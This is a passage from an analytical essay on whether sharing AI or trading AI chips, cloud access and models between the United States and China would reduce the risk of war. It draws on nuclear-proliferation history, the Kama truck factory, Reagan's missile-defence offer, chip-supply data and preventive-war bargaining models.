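The kind of aid matters too. Matthew Kroenig was one of the scholars who replied to Fuhrmann in *Civilian Nuclear Cooperation and the Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues, 2010). His earlier paper, *Importing the Bomb* (2009), found that countries were more likely to get nuclear weapons if they received what he called sensitive assistance, which means help with weapon designs or with the plants that enrich uranium or extract plutonium. On this view, a supplier can still reduce the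 danger by choosing carefully what to share.

In *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017), Nicholas Miller argued that scholars had exaggerated the link between nuclear power and weapons. A nuclear energy programme gives a country skills useful for building weapons, but it also brings in inspectors and foreign engineers, so other governments are more likely to discover a secret weapons project. A country that relies on foreign fuel and parts also has more to lose from sanctions. In the mid-1970s, for example, South Korea planned to buy a French plant for extracting plutonium, but cancelled the purchase after the United States threatened to withhold finance for a South Korean power station.

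About thirty countries run nuclear power stations, and only seven of them have nuclear weapons. Israel and North Korea built weapons without any commercial power stations.

Fuhrmann and Miller disagree less than their titles suggest. Suppose a country has a 0.2% chance of starting a weapons programme in any year, and aid triples this to 0.6%. Over 30 years, the chance that it starts one rises from 6% to 17%. Aid would then be a serious cause of proliferation, even though five out of six recipients would never try to build a bomb. But for an AI supplier, the remaining recipient might be the only one that matters. South Korea's case is also only partly reassuring, because South Korea relied on the United States for defence and finance, and China does not.

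### A truck factory for the Soviet Union

In the early 1970s the United States and the Soviet Union tried to ease their rivalry, a policy known as détente. Henry Kissinger, then Richard Nixon's national security adviser, hoped that growing trade would give the Soviet Union a stake in good relations. Soviet leaders wanted Western machinery to modernise their industry, and their biggest project was a truck factory on the Kama River, about 550 miles east of Moscow.

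According to the CIA's *Truck Production at the Soviet Kama River Plant* (1985), the Soviet Union bought nearly $1.3 billion of Western equipment and engineering help for the factory, including about $500 million from American companies. The factory, the largest of its kind in the world, began producing trucks in 1976. The CIA thought Western help had brought this forward by at least five years.

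Farnsworth (1980), in *Soviet Is Using Trucks U.S. Technology Built in Afghan Operations*, reported that the Soviet forces that had just invaded Afghanistan had Kama trucks with them. The agreement under which Americans helped build the Kama factory had not restricted the trucks' use.

The CIA later estimated that between 45,000 and 65,000 Kama trucks had reached the Soviet armed forces by the end of 1984, about 8–12% of the factory's output up to then. The main model carried 8 tonnes, while many of the trucks it replaced carried 5, so army units could move 60% more without extra drivers. Kama made about 65% of the trucks in use in the Soviet transport units in East Germany that the CIA examined in 1983.

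The Kama truck factory made the Soviet army better supplied, but it probably didn't cause the invasion. Only about 14,000 Kama trucks had gone to the armed forces by the end of 1981, and the Soviet Union was already producing hundreds of thousands of other trucks every year.

It also gave Washington very little leverage. In 1980 and 1981 the United States stopped all shipments of equipment and spare parts to the factory, in response to the invasion and to the crisis in Poland. The cutoff caused short disruptions, but the Soviets soon bought most of what they needed in Western Europe and Japan. When an American company could not deliver an engine assembly line, they bought one from Fiat. Many countries could make truck machinery, so Washington had no chokepoint like the one it has in advanced chips.

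Soviet workers had trouble with the equipment even after it arrived. Most of a batch of 86 automatic riveting machines stopped working within two years, because of rough handling, vandalism and theft. Fire protection systems for the computer rooms stood outside for over a year, and water ruined most of their electrical parts. About 39,000 workers came and left between 1976 and 1979. A rival that receives machines may therefore take years to master them, which limits what it gains at first. But the CIA noted that the Soviets were also learning mass production, and they had made nearly all the equipment for the factory's second phase themselves.

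Détente never produced much trade, so Kama is at most a partial test of whether trade with a rival keeps the peace. In 1974 Congress refused to give the Soviet Union normal tariffs unless it let more of its citizens emigrate, and Moscow cancelled its trade agreement with the United States. By Copeland's theory, Soviet leaders had little future trade to protect when they decided to invade Afghanistan.

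### Reagan's offer to share missile defence

In March 1983 President Ronald Reagan announced research into a shield against nuclear missiles, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI). Reagan saw it as a way to save lives. Soviet leaders feared that the United States could attack first and use the shield to survive the retaliation. A shield that stopped 90% of warheads would not protect the country against a full attack with 6,000, since 600 would get through. But if an American strike had left the Soviet Union with only 300, the shield would let through 30.

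Reagan responded by promising the Soviet Union the same shield. He made the offer in Geneva in 1985, but Mikhail Gorbachev did not find it credible, according to the Nuclear Museum. Reagan repeated it at their next summit, in Reykjavik in October 1986, as part of a treaty under which both countries would also eliminate their ballistic missiles. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, the American record of the talks, shows why Gorbachev still did not believe him. Gorbachev pointed out that the United States would not sell the Soviet Union oil-drilling equipment, automatic machinery or even milk factories. Sharing its most advanced technology, he said, would be "a second American Revolution", and that was not going to happen. Reagan replied that he would give up the project if he thought others would not get the benefits.

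Reagan reminded Gorbachev that the United States had once offered, in the Baruch Plan, to put its nuclear weapons under international control. This was unlikely to reassure a Soviet leader, since Moscow had seen the plan as a trick.

The next morning Reagan offered a binding treaty on sharing and argued that a shield everyone had would threaten no one, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1986) for that session. Gorbachev wanted both countries to confine such research to laboratories for ten years while they cut their arsenals. Reagan thought Congress would not fund SDI on those terms, according to RRCHNM, a history centre at George Mason University. The summit ended without an agreement.

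Reagan may well have been sincere, but he could not commit later presidents to sharing the shield. It would take many years to build, and he had just over two years left in office. A treaty would have needed the Senate's approval, and the Senate had never approved the last big arms treaty, which the two countries signed in 1979. Knowing exactly how a shield works also makes it easier to defeat, so a future president would have had a good reason to keep the details secret.

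The timing made these problems worse, because the United States would have had a shield first and the Soviet Union would have been most vulnerable while it waited for its copy. Aschenbrenner's proposal that the United States share the benefits of superintelligence after winning the race has the same weakness.

Gorbachev judged Reagan's promise by what the United States was already willing to sell. If other leaders reason the same way, ordinary exports might also make larger promises easier to believe. A Chinese leader who has watched Washington ban, allow and tax chip sales within a single year has little reason to expect it to hand over superintelligence.

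In December 1987 Reagan and Gorbachev signed a treaty to destroy all their land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km. Each country's inspectors could watch the other carry out the treaty, so neither had to rely on a promise about the distant future. The United States never built or shared the shield that Reagan had described.

### When both sides have the weapon

None of these offers led to the kind of sharing proposed. Nuclear weapons spread anyway, mostly through national programmes, spying and aid to friendly countries, which allows a different test. If shared strength prevents war, two countries should fight each other less once both have nuclear weapons.

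Waltz thought the spread of nuclear weapons would make war less likely. In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons: More May Be Better* (1981), he argued that governments start wars when they expect to win with bearable losses, and that nuclear weapons make the losses obviously unbearable. He thought a country could deter an enemy with a few weapons that could survive an attack and be used to strike back, even if the enemy had a larger arsenal. In Fearon's terms, Waltz thought nuclear weapons both raise the costs of war and leave governments less room to misjudge them. He wanted the weapons to spread slowly, so that each new owner and its neighbours had time to adjust.

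Scott Sagan replied that the armies and bureaucracies that control nuclear weapons do not behave like a single careful person. He and Kenneth Waltz published their arguments together in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons: A Debate* (1995). Sagan argued that military officers tend to favour preventive war, may neglect to protect their weapons from a first strike, and hide their mistakes. He also drew on research into industrial accidents, which suggests that complicated systems fail in ways nobody planned for.

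One of his examples comes from the Cuban missile crisis. On the night of 25 October 1962, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder, fired at it and set off the sabotage alarm. At an airfield in Wisconsin, faulty wiring set off a different alarm, which signalled pilots to take off for war. They were about to leave in aircraft carrying nuclear weapons when an officer stopped them.

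Waltz could answer that the pilots did not take off, and that no such scare has started a war. Sagan thought luck had a good deal to do with this. Both accept that nuclear weapons make war less attractive and that accidents happen, so they disagree largely about how often each effect decides the outcome and how bad the result would be. Suppose two countries without nuclear weapons have a 1% chance each year of a war that kills a million people, which is an expected toll of 10,000 deaths a year. If both get nuclear weapons, and a war would then kill 50 million, the chance of war has to fall to 0.02%, one-fiftieth of what it was, just to keep the expected toll the same.

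Robert Rauchhaus tested Waltz's claim statistically in *Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis* (2009). He found that war was far less likely between two countries that both had nuclear weapons. Pairs in which only one country had them were more likely to have disputes and wars than pairs in which neither did. These results appear to support parity over a one-sided lead.

Mark Bell and Nicholas Miller challenged them in *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict* (2015). They pointed out that Rauchhaus's estimates implied that two nuclear-armed countries were about 2.7 million times less likely to fight a war. The figure is so extreme because his data contained no such war. When an event never happens in one group, the usual statistical model fits better and better as the estimated risk for that group approaches zero, so the final number means very little. Using methods that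 handle this problem, Bell and Miller found that nuclear-armed pairs were not significantly less likely to fight wars. Pairs with one nuclear-armed country had more low-level conflict, but not more war.

There are too few data to show that Waltz was wrong either. Counting each pair of the five official nuclear powers once for every year after both had tested a bomb gives about 410 observations between 1950 and 2000. In the data that Martin and colleagues used, the average pair of countries was at war in 0.084% of years. At that rate, the chance of seeing no war in 410 observations would be 71% even if nuclear weapons had no effect. But great powers have historically fought more than the average pair. If these countries would otherwise have fought ten times as often, the chance falls to 3%, and the absence of war is much stronger evidence that nuclear weapons mattered. Three of the ten pairs,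 those between the United States, Britain and France, were also allies. How much nuclear weapons mattered depends on how often these countries would have fought without them, which nobody can observe.

India and Pakistan are the hardest case for Waltz. Nuclear weapons may have kept their fights small while making it safer to start them. Both countries tested nuclear weapons in May 1998. A year later Pakistani troops crossed into the Kargil district of Indian-held Kashmir, and the fighting killed roughly 1,000 people or more, enough for many scholars to call it a war. Pakistan may have dared to cross because it had the bomb, which may also be why India kept its forces on its own side of the Line of Control. In May 2025 the two countries attacked each other with missiles and drones for four days before agreeing to stop.

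Even if Waltz is right, his argument does not transfer easily to AI. He argues that two countries with nuclear weapons keep the peace because each could still destroy the other after being attacked. Having equally good AI does not guarantee that ability. If AI helps attackers more than defenders, two equally matched countries could both be tempted to strike first.

### Sharing the lock without the bomb

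The accidents Sagan describes suggest a more modest kind of sharing, in which a country could help its rival keep dangerous weapons under control without making them more powerful.

The best-known nuclear example is the permissive action link, a lock that stops anyone from setting off a weapon without the right code. By the early 1960s the United States had placed many nuclear weapons with its NATO allies in Europe. American officials worried about "an Ally Seizing a Weapon" or a mentally ill person trying to fire one, according to documents published by the National Security Archive. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered locks for all the nuclear weapons in NATO commands (*National Security Action Memorandum No. 160*).

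Some American officials also wanted the Soviet Union to have such locks, because a rogue Soviet officer could start a war that neither government wanted. In December 1962 John McNaughton, a senior Pentagon lawyer, described the American locks in a public speech, partly so that Moscow might copy the idea. It is unclear how much the speech influenced Soviet engineers. Jeffrey Ding argues in *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024) that a country can share a simple safety idea this way, but that more complicated devices require engineers from both sides to work closely together, which is more likely to reveal secrets.

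A lock avoids the main difficulties of the other offers. It hardly changes who would win a war, so the leader can share it without strengthening its rival. The recipient does not have to trust a promise, because it can build and test the lock itself. The country that shares the lock benefits even if the two remain enemies. Calling a technology defensive does not make it safe to share, however. Reagan also presented his shield as a safeguard, but it would have given an advantage to whichever country had it first.

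Safeguards such as locks can still make a government comfortable with taking more risks. Kennedy stopped sending nuclear weapons to Europe until there were plans to fit them with locks. Deliveries then resumed, and by the end of the 1960s the United States had about 7,000 nuclear weapons there.

A recipient may also suspect that the supplier has hidden something harmful in the technology. After the attacks of September 2001, the United States considered giving Pakistan the locks it used to prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, David Sanger and William Broad reported in the *New York Times* in 2007. American officials feared that this would break the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and Pakistanis feared that an American device might contain a hidden switch for disabling their arsenal. The United States instead spent almost $100 million on other help, including helicopters and night-vision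 goggles. Similarly, in 2025 Chinese officials summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chips could be tracked or shut down from abroad.

Sharing safeguards would not reduce a country's fear that its rival will gain a decisive advantage either. The Soviet Union would still have worried about Reagan's proposed missile defence system even if it had perfect locks on its nuclear weapons, and China would still worry about a large American lead in AI even if it had excellent methods for controlling its own. Safeguards reduce the risk of accidental war much more than the risk of a war that a government chooses.

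With AI it can be difficult to separate safety techniques from those that make the technology more powerful. Researchers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind helped to develop a way of training models on people's judgements of their answers, partly to make AI safer. The same method later made chatbots useful enough to sell to hundreds of millions of people. Sharing accident reports, or tests of whether AI agents exceed their permissions, gives away much less, and the Global Times article proposed that the United States and China cooperate on both.

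## Whether AI creates the same dependence as trade

Imports make a country dependent when it uses them up and cannot make them at home. Oil did this to Japan, which had only the oil it had stored once the United States cut off its supply in 1941. The Soviet Union, by contrast, still had its imported machines after the United States cut off exports to the Kama truck factory in 1980.

Some parts of AI are like the oil and others are like the machines. The table sorts them by whether the supplier can cut them off later, whether the recipient can copy them, and whether they add to the recipient's military power.

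| What the recipient gets | Can the supplier cut it off later? | Can the recipient copy it? | Does it add to military power? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | New deliveries only | Slowly and with great difficulty | Yes, until the chips are out of date |
| Rented cloud computing | Yes, at once | No, but it keeps any model it trains there | While access lasts, and later through those models |
| Use of a closed model | Yes, at once | Partly, by training on its answers | A little, and more once copied |
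| Open-weight model | No, only the next version | It already has a full copy | Yes, if it has chips to run it |
| Know-how | No | Yes | Yes, if it has chips to apply it |

A published model therefore makes the recipient stronger but gives it almost no stake in peace. Cloud access does give it a stake, but the supplier can cut off that access within hours, and according to Copeland's theory, the stake restrains a government only while it expects the access to continue.

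### Chips

Chips are very hard to copy. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, compared with Nvidia's 5.9 million. Each Huawei chip has roughly a seventh of the rated computing power of an Nvidia chip, so Huawei's total output of computing power will be less than 4% of Nvidia's. SMIC, which makes Huawei's chips, can fit only about half as many transistors into a given area as TSMC. Huawei is also short of fast memory, and if it used only Chinese-made memory, its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to trail Nvidia's by three to four years until at least 2030.

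Even chips sold as Chinese have depended on foreign suppliers. Huawei's best chip of 2025 contained processors from TSMC and memory from South Korea. TSMC made about 3 million of the processors for a Chinese company that was secretly buying them for Huawei, according to Heim's *Chinese AI Will Match America's*.

A buyer that can't get new AI chips quickly falls behind. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. Suppose a country has 10% of the world's AI computing power and then cannot get any more. If the world's total grows at the same rate as sales, the country's share falls to 4% after one year and 1.6% after two. By contrast, the Kama factory was still producing useful trucks eight years after it opened.

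Smuggling makes a cut-off less effective. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that the chips smuggled into China through 2025 had the computing power of 660,000 Nvidia H100s, a model launched in 2022. That is about a third of all the computing power in the country. The estimate is rough, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Trade records suggest that some of the chips travel through Malaysia. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

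### Rented computing power and closed models

Chinese companies also rent chips in foreign data centres. In April 2026, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimated where China's computing power came from:

| Source | H100-equivalents | Share | After a complete cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 | 16% | China keeps them |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 16% | China keeps them |
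| Chips from Chinese companies | 904,000 | 32% | China keeps them |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 36% | China loses them at once |

The last figure is the least certain and could be anywhere from 600,000 to 1.8 million. If it is about right, a complete cut-off would have immediately deprived China of more than a third of its computing power.

In October the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, put China's total computing power at 4.6 million H100-equivalents. According to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, the institute expected the rented share to grow from 1 million to 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The US licensing rule of November has made that unlikely. Tom's Hardware reports that Zhipu, a Chinese AI company, has delayed releases because of reduced access to advanced chips, and that data centres in the region now have spare computing power. The cut-off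 therefore hurt suppliers as well as customers, as a break in ordinary trade would.

But ending a rental does not take back what the customer has already made with it. The White House says that Moonshot trained Kimi K3, one of China's best models, on banned American chips in Thailand, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*. If the White House is right, Washington could cut off the service Moonshot used, but nobody could recall K3, because anyone can now download it. ChinaTalk had doubted that Chinese companies could use distant data centres for large-scale training, because of delays in the connection.

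The capabilities of closed models leak in a similar way. American companies now use more than half their computing power for reinforcement learning and related techniques, in which a model attempts a problem, often many times, and learns from the attempts that work. Distillation lets a follower skip much of this by training on a stronger model's finished answers. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* describes an experiment in which training on 800,000 examples from the best model of DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory, raised a small model's score on a mathematics test from 14.6% to 45.8%. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that five Chinese companies had collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months.

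Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning, and Anthropic says its defences have cut the data that copiers collect by 90–99%. Hiding the reasoning is less effective at preventing the copying of programming skills. ChinaTalk points out that customers still see the code a model writes and the steps it takes, such as editing files. A Chinese company can train its own model on these and run tests to check which code works.

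Copying also creates a kind of dependence, because the copier needs access to each new model to keep up. By the estimate given earlier, losing that access would roughly double China's lag. But the copier keeps what it has already learned, including anything useful to its army. Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* notes that distillation produces smaller, cheaper models, which should be easier to run on the limited hardware of a ship or drone.

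### Published models and know-how

With open-weight models, the United States is often the recipient. MacCarthy reports that Airbnb uses Alibaba's Qwen for customer service, and that Perplexity, Cursor, DoorDash and the legal software company Harvey also use Chinese models. Chinese open models account for more than a third of business use on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models.

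American companies that use Chinese models would lose little if relations broke down, because they would keep the models they have, and services such as OpenRouter make it easy to switch to others. According to MacCarthy, China is already moving to keep its most capable models closed. If it does, American users' Chinese models would slowly go out of date, and they might have to pay more for American ones. China's rare-earth restrictions, by contrast, stopped some of Ford's production within weeks.

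A published model provides more substantial strength. The Chinese and American armies can each run Kimi K3 on their own computers without anybody abroad knowing. The American and British governments jointly judged K3 to be about six months behind American models in cyber capabilities.

Know-how can spread even when its owner tries to keep it secret. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* recounts how a small team of academics with limited public information nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release. Several other laboratories built their own reasoning models soon after OpenAI released its first, o1. Just knowing that an idea works sometimes helps, because others can then spend money on it with more confidence.

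Researchers also carry know-how when they change jobs, but so far these moves have mostly benefited the United States. Qian reports in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still there in 2025. People of Chinese origin made up 35.7% of the top AI researchers in the United States that year. The United States therefore depends partly on people from its main rival for its lead in AI, although Beijing has no easy way to call them back.

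### The gap in models and the gap in computing power

The best Chinese models are months behind the best American ones. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute found that leading Chinese open-weight models matched closed models released four to seven months earlier, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025. It may have widened since July. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on an index of many benchmarks, while the leading Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47. ChinaTalk adds about two months to the usual estimates because American companies often hold back their best models.

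The gap in computing power is far larger. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that, since 2022, 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips China makes itself. Chinese companies owned an even smaller share, just over 5% of the total at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), which left out smuggled and rented chips. ChinaTalk, which includes both, estimates that China could use about an eighth of the total.

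Huawei runs one of China's largest AI data centres at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, published on 6 November 2026, estimates that the site has a capacity of 81,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI used satellite images of the cooling equipment to work out how much power the site could use, and from that how many chips it held. The estimated capacity is 7% of that of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

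China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, so electricity is not what holds it back. But Nvidia's latest chips do about 2.5 times as much work as China's for the same power, according to Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*. A Chinese data centre with the same power supply as an American one would therefore have only about 40% of the American centre's computing power.

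DeepSeek's experience shows that switching to Chinese chips is hard but possible. In 2025, SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* reported that using Huawei chips had delayed the training of DeepSeek's next model, and that the company still ran its models mostly on Western hardware. DeepSeek has since been moving its software from Nvidia's platform to Huawei's. According to TechNode, it said in December 2026 that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips were handling substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model. Training a model is harder than running a finished one, but there are signs of progress there too. Meituan, best known for food delivery, says it trained a model with a trillion parameters on 50,000 Chinese chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines that claim.

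China is close behind in models despite being far behind in chips, partly because of distillation. Another reason is that each step up in a model's ability requires several times more computing power than the last. The Institute for Progress estimates that a 16-fold advantage in computing power should produce a lead of about 13 months, or a little over three months for each doubling.

Using AI is different, because twice as many chips can run about twice as many copies of a model. Heim compares chips to production lines, since a company with few lines can still make one excellent product but cannot make many.

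Chip sales would therefore do much more for China's use of AI than for the quality of its best models. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* considers a US sale to China of three million H200s, which would provide more computing power than China could produce for itself until 2028 or 2029. An H200 counts as about one H100-equivalent, so the sale would raise China's October total of 4.6 million H100-equivalents by about 65%. China as a whole could then run about 65% more AI, but its leading laboratories' models would gain a little over two months if those laboratories got their usual share.

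### Ding's theory of slow adoption

Jeffrey Ding considers whether it matters more to have the best model or to use AI widely in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). The book is about general-purpose technologies, such as steam engines and electricity, which nearly every part of an economy can use. In China Leadership Monitor's *CLM Insights Interview with Jeffrey Ding*, he says that technologies "only make their mark when they diffuse to a population of potential users".

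Ding explains the rise of great powers by how widely they spread new technology through their economies, whereas many historians look at who led the newest industries. In the late nineteenth century Germany led the world in chemicals, but the United States became the leading economy. Ding credits America's many ordinary mechanical engineers, who brought machine tools into one industry after another. A century later Japan led in memory chips and consumer electronics, but the United States used computers across more of its economy and stayed ahead.

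This takes decades. An interview reproduced in Climateer Investing's *China vs. USA* (2026) describes the contest between the United States and China as a "diffusion marathon". If wider use of AI let a country grow by 3% a year instead of 2%, after five years its economy would be only 5% larger than it would otherwise have been, but after 40 years it would be 48% larger. As Ding told ChinaTalk, a country can convert economic strength into military strength.

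If Ding is right, a rival that copies or downloads a leading model gains less than it seems to. It still needs chips to run the model on a large scale, engineers who can adapt it, and companies willing to change how they work. Large sales of chips would matter more than any single published model. The balance of power would also shift slowly enough for governments to anticipate the change and bargain over it. This does not guarantee peace, since Moltke wanted war in 1914 because of a change in Russia's army that he expected to take two or three years.

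China's policy fits the theory. Its AI Plus programme aims to bring AI into manufacturing, health care and government services, according to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*. In *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment could reconfigure the AI race*, Bego (2026) thinks China is better placed in the race to spread and apply AI than in the one to build the most advanced models. But Qian warns that people often mistake Beijing's plans for achievements. In *The Diffusion Deficit in Scientific and Technological Power* (2023), Ding himself argued that China had been worse at adopting new technologies than at inventing them. Epoch AI finds that China's six leading AI companies earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together. Revenue understates how much people use Chinese models, because many are cheap or free.

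AI may also spread faster than electricity did. Factories had to install new motors and rearrange their floors to benefit from electricity, while a company can start using an AI model over the internet. Epoch AI calculates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, although actual use may have grown at a different rate.

Ding's theory is mainly about economies, which is a more serious limit for questions of war. An intelligence agency can use AI to break into a power grid without waiting for farms and hospitals to adopt it. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with much greater ability to carry out cyberattacks. *China is scared of AI* (Chan, 2026) reports that the head of China's main security agency later warned that critical infrastructure was now vulnerable. Having such a model could matter a great deal to an agency planning an attack of this kind,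 even if hardly anyone else in the country used AI.

### AI that speeds up its own research

Others think AI could change the balance of power long before it spreads through an economy, because its most important early use is in AI research. Only one company would have to use AI this way. Copies of a model would do the work of researchers and build a better model, whose copies would then do the same work faster. The number of chips the company had would determine how many copies it could run.

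Anthropic argues along these lines in its May 2026 paper, where it calls computing power the most important ingredient in AI and says there is only limited time to secure a lead. If AI progress became five times as fast, a country seven months behind would lack as much progress as previously took 35 months.

AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* argues that the outcome depends on when the acceleration comes. If it comes in 2027 or 2028, the paper expects America's advantage in chips to be decisive. It argues that strict controls on equipment and components could delay China's self-sufficiency in chips until the late 2030s. But if the acceleration comes in the 2030s, it expects China to be in a strong position, with more chips of its own and plentiful energy.

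The case for a sudden break also has weaknesses. Automated researchers would still need chips for their experiments, and progress could slow again if each improvement keeps requiring several times more computing power. Rivals might copy the results, as they did with reasoning models. A country would also need time to turn better AI into weapons and train its forces to use them. These obstacles don't rule out an acceleration that lasts long enough to matter.

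If the acceleration did happen, dependence would restrain governments less. Being able to buy chips for the next 20 years matters a lot if the contest lasts that long, but very little if leaders think the next 12 months will settle it. A supplier would also have a stronger reason to cut off its rival during those months, and the rival would know this.

Chan finds that American AI companies are concentrating on AI that improves AI, and that their leaders think a runaway acceleration could be close. Chinese companies are working on it too, but they have less computing power and think the acceleration is a long way off. Chinese policymakers seem to agree, and care more about secure supplies and wider use. As long as they hold this view, they have reason to treat a shortage of foreign chips largely as an economic problem.

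### Where the comparison with globalisation holds

The comparison works best for chips and the network of companies that make them. Insurance Business' *US AI imports surge, report finds* cites a study by the insurer Allianz Trade, which found that exports of AI-related goods, including semiconductors and computing equipment, reached $3.8 trillion in 2025. That was 15% of world trade and twice the figure for 2014. China was the largest exporter, with 18%, followed by Taiwan with 12%. This is ordinary trade in goods that buyers have to keep buying, and a war over Taiwan would interrupt much of it.

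China and the United States also depend on each other in this network. SemiAnalysis reports that Howard Lutnick, the American commerce secretary, said Washington had to let Nvidia resume sales to China to restart Chinese shipments of essential materials. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (2026) argues that China needs foreign markets to earn money from anything beyond the models.

The dependence is unequal, however. Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to shocks in the supply of chips as the United States is. By Morrow's argument, this could tempt Washington to press harder in a dispute even while it makes Beijing more cautious. Unequal dependence also pushes customers in China and elsewhere to find other suppliers. Nvidia supplies the main chips for 45% of the projects tracked in CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, which covers governments trying to build AI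 under their own control. CNAS says this reliance on American companies is one of the reasons for such projects.

Cloud services and closed models fit the comparison less well. Customers pay for them regularly, as they do for oil, and both sides lose if the sales stop. But the supplier can cut off access without warning and without a military blockade. How much these services discourage war therefore depends almost entirely on whether the customer trusts the supplier's government, and neither the United States nor China has given the other much reason for trust since 2018.

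Published models and know-how do not create the dependence that trade does, so any case for sharing them with a rival has to rest on the balance of power. Selling chips would also make China stronger, but China would need replacements within a few years, and according to Epoch AI's projections it will not be able to make comparable chips before 2030.

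## Whether an AI lead would provoke a preventive attack

China's leaders may come to believe that the contest over AI will end before their country can make chips as good as Nvidia's. A government that believes this might prefer to fight early, while it still has a good chance of winning. This reasoning underlies Thompson's fear for TSMC and Aschenbrenner's expectation that the years before one side wins will be dangerous. Fearon's bargaining model needs a second period to show when such an attack would make sense.

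### Fighting now or bargaining later

Suppose two states, A and B, dispute a prize worth 100 this period and another 100 next period. A is pulling ahead in AI, so B would have a 70% chance of winning a war now but only a 10% chance later. Each side would lose 10 by fighting, whoever wins. The winner of a war now would keep the prize in both periods.

If B attacks now, it can expect 70% of 200, minus 10, which is 130. If it waits, the most A can give it this period is the whole prize, 100. Next period a war will be worth only 10 − 10 = 0 to B, so A can keep everything without B fighting over it. Peace can therefore give B at most 100, which is less than the 130 it expects from attacking now, so B attacks.

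Both sides would be better off with a different deal. A can expect 50 from a war now (30% of 200, minus 10). If A gave B the whole prize this period and 40 next period, B would get 140 and A would get 60. But next period A could expect 80 from a war (90 − 10), more than the 60 it would get by keeping its promise, and B can foresee this. Game Theory 101's *Preventive War* describes the declining state as choosing between war on good terms today, with the losses that fighting brings, and peace on bad terms tomorrow, without those losses.

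Sharing AI and trading more could each change B's decision:

| Situation | What B can expect from attacking now | The most that peace can give B | What B does |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pulls far ahead | 130 | 100 | Attacks |
| Sharing keeps B's later chance of victory at 60% | 130 | 150 | Can accept a deal |
| Interdependence raises B's cost of war to 45 | 95 | 100 | Can accept a deal |

With a 60% chance of victory next period, B could expect 60 − 10 = 50 from a war then, so A would have to leave it at least that much. A can also offer up to 100 now, so peace could give B as much as 150. B expects 130 from attacking, which A could match by offering 80 now and 50 later. Even a 40% chance of victory next period would be just enough for a deal, so a deal does not require full equality.

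Interdependence instead makes attacking less attractive. For B, an attack is worth 140 minus the cost of war, so it is worth less than 100 if that cost exceeds 40. The original cost was 10, so lost trade would have to add more than 30 to prevent the attack, whereas it added only 5 in the earlier one-period example.

All this assumes that both governments know the numbers, give the two periods equal weight and care only about the average result. It also assumes that A keeps getting stronger whatever they agree, that A cannot hand over next period's prize in advance, and that sharing does not change B's chance of victory today. With only two periods, B has no reason to attack unless its chance of winning now is above 55%. That sounds too high for China against the United States, but "winning" here only means ending A's lead, which might be easier than defeating its armed forces.

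### Why AI might fit the pattern

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the assumptions used to justify an American race to superintelligence are also reasons not to race. These assumptions are that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this. If both are right, China would see an American project as a threat to its survival and would have reason to attack the data centres or chip factories behind it.

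In their view, the United States could avoid this danger only if its rivals did not grasp what superintelligence meant, if it could hide the project, or if its rivals thought they could win the race themselves. The first condition contradicts the case for racing, and a project this large would be hard to hide. The third condition requires a race close enough for the United States to lose. It also resembles the case for shared strength, since a rival that expects to keep up has less reason to attack.

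Katzke and Futerman argue that a state could attack a nuclear power despite the risk of nuclear retaliation. It could gamble on a limited strike, using cyberattacks or conventional weapons, and hope that the victim would also want to avoid a nuclear war.

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang also expect attacks, but they think the prospect of them is stabilising. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), they predict that states would sabotage any rival's bid for sole dominance through AI, first with covert cyberattacks and, if necessary, by bombing data centres. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. They argue that governments have little reason to start such a project if they know their rivals would wreck it.

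The example helps explain why belief in a permanent lead would be so dangerous. Suppose the prize lasts for ten periods instead of two, one war settles all of them, and peace still gives B nothing after the first. B would then attack if its chance of victory were above 11%, because 11% of 1,000, minus 10, equals the 100 it could get from peace. A government that expects to lose everything forever might therefore start a war it would probably lose.

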